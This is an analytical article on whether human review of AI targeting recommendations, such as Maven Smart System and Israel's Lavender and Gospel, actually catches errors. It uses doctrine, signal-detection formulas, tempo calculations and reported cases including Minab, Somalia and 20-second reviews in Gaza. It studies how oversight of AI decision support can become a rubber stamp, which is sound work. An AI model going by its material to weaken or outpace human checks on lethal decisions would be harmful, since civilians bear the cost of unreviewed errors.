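# When human review of AI targeting recommendations is a real check

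## Where human review sits in AI-assisted targeting

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, identify and rank the people and objects that an armed force may attack. The software analyzes more drone video, satellite imagery and intercepted communications than any staff could review. It is a decision support system, meaning that it recommends or ranks targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces that use such systems point to that person as the safeguard. On March 11, 2026, less than two weeks into the US air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told the media that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

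In practice several people stand between a recommendation and a strike. They check different things, and some of them can only advise.

### From detection to strike

Two public documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the American procedure. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out the general cycle, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) provides the detail. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved changes to the doctrine in April 2026, so some details may have changed since. This section illustrates the steps with an invented case in which the software flags a warehouse outside a town as a missile store.

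**Detection.** Drones and satellites film the warehouse, receivers pick up radio traffic nearby, and a military database may already hold an entry for the site, with a code for its function. A computer-vision model labels the trucks outside as missile carriers. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label, which is the first chance for a person to stop the recommendation.

**Nomination.** If the label stands, someone nominates the warehouse for development as a target. Analysts build an electronic folder with its location and function, the imagery and sources, and the effect they expect from an attack. An independent reviewer compares the folder with the written standards and can send it back with reasons.

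**Vetting.** Intelligence agencies then judge whether the warehouse is a missile store. The standard voters are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each can concur, concur with comments, disagree, or abstain if it lacks relevant intelligence or expertise. They normally have ten working days, or 48 hours for an expedited request, and a session should cover about 20 targets. They vote only on whether the target is described accurately, and others decide whether to attack it.

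The commander may attack a target even after a vote against it, or skip vetting altogether. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that skipping vetting could significantly raise the commander's risk. In 2018 they described it as an optional step for targets that the commander thinks are easy to mischaracterize or may have both civilian and military uses, saying that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies.

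**Validation.** A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether an attack would comply with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A senior officer, often the head of operations, decides whether to remove the warehouse from the target lists or add it, sometimes with restrictions on how or when anyone may attack it.

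**Collateral damage.** Planners choose a weapon for the warehouse, and trained staff estimate who and what else it would hit. If the expected harm is high, planners may choose another weapon. If it exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

**The commander's approval.** By this stage, the warehouse is one line on a draft list of targets in order of priority. The joint force commander, or a delegate, receives a briefing with the list and approves, rejects or changes it.

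Before the strike, the attacking unit has to confirm that the warehouse is where the folder places it and that hitting it still serves the commander's purpose. The people involved keep identifying the target, and can still cancel, until the weapon is on its way. Staff must also drop a target from the list when its supporting intelligence passes a set age, and it can't return until it is vetted and validated again.

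Planned targets follow that route. When a target turns up during operations, such as a mobile launcher, the staff run a faster series of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They still do the legal check, the identification and the damage estimate, but in shortened form and often with less detail on file. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the approval process can be much shorter still.

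Most of the people who review a strike on the warehouse do not check whether it is a missile store. The lawyer and the people who estimate the damage take that description largely from the target folder. The analyst who looks at the label, the agencies that vet the target and the unit that makes the last identification do test the description, but vetting is optional. If the folder relies on an old database entry, even a competent lawyer can reach the wrong conclusion. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military's preliminary assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, cited outdated intelligence maps as a factor.

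### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main American software for AI-assisted targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (now self-styled Department of War) began in 2017 to sort drone video with computer vision. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, according to the department's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

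Maven Smart System handles much of the sequence above. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it detects targets. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and users confirm or correct the labels. From late 2024 the system also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could use it to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

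Later in the process, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the strike, and the user compares them on time, distance and fuel. The user then gives the order in the same interface and watches the result. After the attack, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, an operator goes from a detected target to a choice of aircraft to an order. The account includes no vetting or legal validation. This doesn't prove that US forces skip those steps, since people demonstrating software have little reason to dwell on legal review. But outsiders can't tell from the demonstrations which reviews still happen outside the software, using other evidence.

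CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", as quoted by Klare. The CSIS productivity figures measure speed and staffing, which doesn't settle Amaral's concern, because a staff can process targets quickly whether or not its reviewers notice the bad ones.

Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the definition in Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). They define an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human intervention. The Pentagon adopted much the same definition in its Directive 3000.09 in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian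 for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The case for treating the two differently therefore depends on that person, and it is much weaker if he or she becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its settings or the rules for its use. The Patriot air-defense missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Some other weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

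### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers studied this kind of work long before Maven. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others call it supervisory control, in which a person monitors and directs an automated process instead of doing the task by hand. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe it as a chain. The person looks at displays and gives commands to a computer, and the computer observes and acts on the world through its sensors and machinery.

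So the supervisor learns what is happening mostly from the display. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and nothing in the control room indicated it. The operators, facing hundreds of alarms, misdiagnosed the problem and took actions that made the accident worse.

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels for how much of a decision the computer takes over:

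1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
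10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

At Level 5, approval by consent, the machine does nothing until a person approves. At Level 6, approval by exception, it proceeds unless a person stops it in time. If the reviewer has looked away, the strike is held up at Level 5 but goes ahead at Level 6. This is a real advantage of consent, but only when the reviewer fails to respond. If the reviewer approves out of habit, the strike goes ahead under either rule.

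Giving a whole system one level of automation can also mislead. Cummings and colleagues cite a later proposal, by Raja Parasuraman and others, to split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and give each stage its own level. On that scheme, Maven is at about level 5 in the last stage, since a user has to order the strike, but in the first two stages software searches the imagery and sorts thousands of detections before the user sees any of them. The officer who consents to the strike is also consenting to the results of that earlier work, and usually can't redo it.

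### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses simpler terms. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot continue unless they act, which corresponds to approval by consent. A person is "on the loop" if the process runs by itself while they watch and can step in, which corresponds to approval by exception. The April 2026 change to US targeting doctrine moves from "in the loop" toward "on the loop" by providing for "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in the wording that Wondrasek quotes.

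The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in the process, not how much that person knows, how long they have, or whether their refusal would hold. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) concludes from research on autonomy in weapons that having a human in either position does not guarantee the quality of their involvement, and reports concern that decision-makers will become "rubber stamps". An officer on the loop with ten minutes and a separate source of imagery may well stop more bad strikes than an officer in the loop who has only an approval button and a queue of recommendations.

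Kahn (2025) goes further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. One of her examples is the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from a US aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than a person can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. In its manual, the Navy instructs pilots to stay out of the loop and monitor closely.

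The example applies only partly to targeting. Every catapult launch is the same maneuver, and a bad one is obvious within seconds, but a wrong target can look normal until after the strike, sometimes long after. Kahn's point about the label still holds. Putting a person at the controls is a design choice, and whether it prevents errors has to be checked.

Review can satisfy every one of these labels and still be nominal, meaning that a person formally approves each recommendation but would rarely notice or stop a wrong one. When the software is right, nominal and careful review are hard to tell apart because both end in approval. The difference appears when the software is wrong. Suppose the warehouse holds flour, but the label on the screen, the folder, the reviewers, the few minutes they have, and the commander waiting for the list are all the same. For a single strike, the test is whether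 the outcome would have differed had the recommendation been wrong. Over many such cases, the measure is the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or sends back.

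## How to measure whether a review catches errors

Reviewing target recommendations is a detection task. Most recommendations are right, and the reviewer has to pick out the wrong ones. A recommendation is wrong if the target is not what it describes, such as when a supposed missile store is really a flour warehouse. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyzes human oversight of AI as a detection task, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems the same way.

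A reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation (a catch), approve a wrong one (a miss), approve a correct one, or reject a correct one (a false veto). The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-veto rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject all the correct ones.

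### A worked example

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false-veto rate of 10% rejects 30 of the 50 wrong targets and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Of the 875 targets approved, 20 (2.3%) are wrong, compared with 5% without review.

A reviewer who rejects 12.5% of the list at random, without opening any folders, also approves 875 targets, but about 44 of them are wrong, which is 5% again. The table adds other reviewers for the same list.

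| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong among approved | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Rejects 12.5% at random | 875 | 44 | 5.0% |
| Catches 60%, vetoes 10% of correct targets | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Catches all 50, vetoes 75 correct targets | 875 | 0 | 0% |
| Catches none, vetoes 125 correct targets | 875 | 50 | 5.7% |

Four of the five have the same approval rate, but their results range from perfect to worse than no review. So a military can't use the number of targets its reviewers turned down to show that its review works.

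In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, C the catch rate and V the false-veto rate, then

error rate after review = p(1 − C) ÷ (p(1 − C) + (1 − p)(1 − V))

The numerator is the wrong targets that pass review, and the denominator is all the targets that pass. If C equals V, the formula reduces to p, so rejecting targets at random does not lower the error rate. Review lowers it only if the reviewer rejects wrong targets more often than correct ones.

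Only 30 of the 125 vetoes in the example were justified, fewer than one in four. If better software cut the wrong targets from 50 to 10, the same reviewer would reject 6 wrong targets and 99 correct ones, so about one veto in 18 would be justified. A commander who looked into the vetoes would mostly find correct targets rejected by mistake, even though the reviewer was still stopping 60% of the errors.

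### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they can't tell wrong targets from correct ones, or because they can tell them apart fairly well but are reluctant to reject the AI's recommendations. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can be used to measure the two causes separately.

Imagine that each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations produce more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong targets look convincing and some correct ones look odd. The theory usually treats each group as a bell curve, with the same spread for both. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The decision threshold, or criterion, written c, is the amount of doubt at which the reviewer starts rejecting, measured from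 the midpoint between the two centers. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, which for target review become:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-veto rate)

c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-veto rate))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. It converts 60% to 0.25 and 10% to −1.28, so the reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of 1.53 and a threshold of about 0.51. The person who rejects at random has a sensitivity of zero.

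Suppose a commander tells the first reviewer to be stricter but provides no extra time or information. This shifts the reviewer's threshold without changing their sensitivity. To catch 80% of errors, the reviewer would have to veto 24% of correct targets, leaving 728 approvals, 10 of them wrong. If the commander instead complains about lost targets and the reviewer's false-veto rate drops to 2%, the catch rate falls to 30% and 35 wrong targets get through. To catch more errors without losing more correct targets, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity, which requires better evidence, more skill or more time.

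Where the threshold ought to sit depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, sets out the standard rule. For targeting, it means rejecting a recommendation when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong target as from a correct one, where

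β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of a false veto ÷ stakes of a miss)

With 5% of recommendations wrong, the first term is 19. If a wrong strike were no worse than a lost target, the reviewer should reject only on very strong evidence of error. The reviewer in the example rejects at a ratio of about 2.2, which makes sense only if a wrong strike is roughly nine times as bad as a lost target. At the same sensitivity, a threshold that catches 80% of errors implies that a wrong strike is about 21 times as bad. Every threshold implies a judgment like this about how to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, even if nobody has stated it openly.

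Software can also change the threshold. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group worked alone. Three groups saw an AI's answer, which was right 70% of the time, either by itself or with explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw an answer accepted a theme on less evidence than the control group did. The fifth group did not differ significantly from the control group. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the change in threshold.

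The equivalent in targeting would be approving a strike on weaker evidence because the software had recommended it. But the evidence for this effect comes from word puzzles, a very different task. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of the task, so the result is weak evidence about trained intelligence analysts.

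### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer's catch rate can vary with how common errors are. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

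The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the normal workload. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the normal workload.

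The two settings also differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, but the opposite happened. Applying the formulas above to the study's figures gives a higher threshold for reporting cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory (0.16 against −0.28) and somewhat lower sensitivity (1.37 against 1.79), although 50 cases of each kind are too few to draw a firm conclusion about the difference in sensitivity.

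*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

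Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right. They usually hear that there was nothing to find, and they come to expect that. Target reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. But radiologists who read screening images in batches don't get immediate feedback either, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

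Some kinds of error are also much rarer than others, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A target list might have an error rate of 5%, mostly misread vehicles, with a school on a former military site turning up once in several thousand targets. Reviewers could have a good overall catch rate on that list and still miss the school.

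Researchers disagree about why people miss rare things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses are hasty responses, which people can correct if they are able to change their answer. That is encouraging for a target list drawn up days ahead, when reviewers still have time to correct a mistake, but a correction cannot help after the strike.

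Searchers' tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* covers seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of work in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by scattering known targets through the task, but mainly for targets that resembled the known ones.

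None of these experiments tested target reviewers, who judge a whole folder rather than just search a picture for an object. If the effect carries over, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Suppose an upgrade cuts the wrong recommendations from 50 in 1,000 to 10, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40% because errors are rarer. The number of wrong targets that get through would fall from 20 to 6, so the upgrade is still worth having. But the reviewer would catch only 4 of the 10 errors, instead of 6 at the old rate. For the same reason, an exercise full of planted errors would overstate the catch rate in real reviews. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding known cases in ordinary work at a realistic rate, and a seeded test of target reviewers would have to do the same.

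### Maven's recognition accuracy

Applying the formula to Maven requires knowing what share of its recommendations are wrong, which the Pentagon doesn't publish. The nearest public figures measure how often the software correctly identifies an object in an image. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The first models' accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

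These numbers are out of date, because the software has changed a great deal since 2024, and no newer comparison with analysts appears to be public. A recognition error also does not always lead to a wrong target, since analysts can correct the label long before anyone proposes a strike.

Even in 2024, nobody could have worked out from the two percentages how often an analyst would catch Maven's mistakes. Suppose the software gets 40 of 100 images wrong and the analyst gets 16 wrong. Assume that the analyst judges each image afresh and rejects any label that doesn't match. If the analyst makes the same mistake as the software on all 16, then 16 of the 40 wrong labels get through and the catch rate is 60%. If the analyst's mistakes all fall on images that the software got right, the catch rate is 100%, but the analyst also rejects 16 of the 60 correct labels, or 27%. Relying on the same faulty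 data leads the analyst and the software to make the same mistakes, which pushes the catch rate toward 60%.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Another approach is to examine the results of the strikes rather than the review. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) attempts this by comparing US strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those from the two years after. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, published the study with the news site The Intercept in November 2026.

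Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5. Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

That conclusion is fair, but the data don't show that Maven made things worse. Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes with civilian casualties is based on around 9 cases before Maven and a little over 30 after, so the difference between the two periods could easily be chance.

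Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reported that Amnesty International dated the surge in bombing to early 2017, so the period before Maven already contains part of it. More strikes would also be consistent with Maven working as intended, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

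The death counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that several forces operate in Somalia and that it is easy to attribute one country's strike to another. In early 2020, Airwars counted at least 71 civilian deaths since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has either found more cases or changed how it counts. US Africa Command's official total in 2020 was two.

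Even without these problems, the data would not isolate the effect of the review. The number of wrong targets that are struck is the number of recommendations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that the reviewer misses. A rise in any of the three produces more wrong strikes, and someone who sees only the strikes can't tell which one rose. False vetoes don't appear in the data. Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of wrong targets, because a strike on a real fighter can kill bystanders, and a strike on the wrong building may kill no one if the building is empty.

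Individual cases can be just as hard to judge. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. If they were, the commander approved a wrong target. But the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

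An official inquiry may not reveal how well a review catches errors, even when its findings are public. The Pentagon investigated a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, and found that the force had followed standard operating procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). That finding doesn't show how often those procedures would stop a wrong strike.

Outside comparisons are getting harder to make. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. That leaves hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with. DeCamp (2026) writes in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

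## Tempo: how many targets, and how long for each

How well a reviewer can tell wrong targets from correct ones depends partly on how long they have for each. The average depends on how many reviewers are working and how fast the cases arrive:

minutes per case = reviewers on duty × 60 ÷ cases per hour

According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Some critics say that pace contributed to the Minab school strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so ten reviewers on duty could each spend 14.4 minutes on a target. A one-hour review of every target would take 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 126 people working eight-hour shifts.

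This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of that day. Staff vet many targets before a campaign begins, sometimes years before, and then only have to confirm that nothing has changed. Reviewers also don't have to divide their time equally. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are simple and take five minutes each, the same ten reviewers have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. But someone has to pick out the 200, and a school listed as a military building may look simple.

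The formula applies separately to each group that reviews a target. Global Security Review answers critics of AI targeting by pointing out that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders make the final decision. The time available for each of these three checks depends on how many people carry it out. A single commander who approved all 1,000 targets one by one over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each.

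### What hurrying does to a reviewer

People make more mistakes when they have less time to gather evidence, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested this on radiologists in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015). Five radiologists reading CT scans had major misses in 6 of 60 cases at their normal speed and in 16 of 60 at twice that speed. Because the study had only five readers, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

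In laboratory tasks, sensitivity usually stays at zero for a short time, climbs quickly and then levels off. A common formula for this is

d′ = λ × (1 − e^(−(t − δ) ÷ τ))

Here t is the time available, δ is the time before the person learns anything useful, λ is the highest sensitivity the evidence allows, and τ sets how slowly sensitivity rises. Suppose, using invented values, that λ is 2, the reviewer needs two minutes to open and read the folder (δ), and τ is ten minutes. If the reviewer keeps vetoing 10% of correct targets, the catch rate is 76% with an hour per target, 56% with 14.4 minutes, and 13% with 2.9 minutes, which is barely better than the 10% expected from rejecting a tenth of the list at random.

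Ten reviewers would have those 2.9 minutes per target if the load rose from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. If 5% of recommendations were wrong in both cases, about 22 wrong targets a day would get through at the lower volume and 217 at the higher one. That is nearly ten times as many errors from five times as many targets, because each reviewer would also catch a smaller share of the errors. A second hour per target would catch almost no additional errors, and extra time wouldn't help a reviewer who has no evidence that could expose the mistake.

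Time pressure also changes what people look at. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988), people chose between gambles on a computer, opening boxes one at a time to see the odds and payoffs, so the experimenters could track what they read. With a limit of 25 seconds, they mostly spent less time on each item and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also skipped much of the information and tended to switch from weighing up each gamble as a whole to comparing the gambles on one feature at a time.

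Choosing a gamble is very different from judging a target folder, which may take minutes or hours to read. If the pattern carries over, a hurried reviewer would check one or two features of every target and leave the rest of the folder unread. That may even be the best use of a minute, since in computer simulations by the same researchers, some simple rules did better under a tight deadline than a thorough method cut short. So an armed force that can spare only a minute per target should work out beforehand which check is most likely to expose an error.

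### Veto windows

Approval by exception puts a deadline on the review. Suppose the software proposes 42 strikes an hour, a proper check takes 15 minutes, and four reviewers are on duty. Together they can check 16 strikes an hour. Under approval by consent, the other 26 wait. The commander can see the backlog and has to add reviewers, accept fewer strikes or tell people to hurry. Under approval by exception, the 26 go ahead unchecked, so the commander sees no backlog.

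The overall catch rate is the share of cases that reviewers check times the share of errors they catch in those cases. Reviewers who check only 16 of 42 cases and catch 60% of the errors in them catch about 23% of all errors, unless they can tell which cases are most likely to contain errors and check those first.

Hiring more reviewers helps only if the window for each target is long enough to finish a check. If the machine waits two minutes before acting and a check takes 15, nobody can finish one, however many people are on duty. The reviewer can stop a strike that looks wrong at a glance but has to guess about the rest, so those strikes are close to automatic.

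A commander could order reviewers to veto everything they haven't finished checking. That amounts to approval by consent, and at this pace it would stop nearly every strike, including correct ones. Air defense crews accept short windows because an incoming missile leaves them only seconds to respond, which is why the Patriot has an automatic mode. A warehouse doesn't move, so a two-minute window for attacking one would be a choice rather than a necessity.

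Requiring a reviewer to approve each target doesn't remove the time pressure either. A reviewer with a long queue and a commander waiting can approve targets as quickly as a veto window would force them to decide.

### How fast Maven's users work

The best-known figures on Maven's speed come from exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the corps and watched one of the exercises. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If a single cell of 20 people divided those decisions among themselves and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

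The comparison with 2003 doesn't cover errors. The corps was also firing at practice targets on a range, where there are no civilians to check for and a mistake does much less harm.

The Army told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day on a recent deployment and could reach 5,000 with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 after, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These are counts of targets the software can process, and a force may strike far fewer. The table shows what each rate would mean if people reviewed every target.

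| Targets | Time per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers on duty for a one-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| 55 a day | 4 hours 22 minutes | 3 |
| 1,000 a day | 14.4 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 a day | 2.9 minutes | 209 |
| 1,000 an hour | 36 seconds | 1,000 |

Admiral Cooper, quoted at the start as saying that humans make the final decision, said in the same message that AI can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Both statements can be true, since AI may find a launcher in satellite images in seconds and a person may then spend an hour on the decision. But there appears to be no public figure for how long US reviewers spend on a target.

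Members of Congress heard the case against this speed at a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets, and that human approval may not be enough to keep control. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None was a serving Pentagon official, so the hearing was a weak test of whether the military can answer these warnings.

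### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most detailed public dispute about time per target concerns two systems that the Israeli military has used in the Gaza war. Human Rights Watch (2024) says that the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, and that Lavender rates people by their suspected ties to armed groups. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel produced 100 a day, according to the NZ Herald. By mid-December 2023, ten weeks into the war, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

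For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

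If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake. The 20-second check could catch a woman marked in error, but a man with no role in any armed group would pass it. The catch rate for that kind of mistake would be close to zero, however carefully the officer checked.

The number of targets doesn't seem to explain the 20 seconds. The officer said he reviewed dozens a day, according to UPI (2024). Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. He may have had other duties, but the accounts suggest that the army asked for little more review than that. Officers said most people on the list were of such low importance that they spent only seconds on each, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the anonymous sources. A check of the likely harm to civilians still followed the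 20 seconds, according to the officer's account in Common Dreams.

The Israeli military rejects this account. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The military's rules require an analyst to examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer to approve the target, and an operational commander to decide, after an individual assessment, whether to strike. The statement gives no duration for any of these steps.

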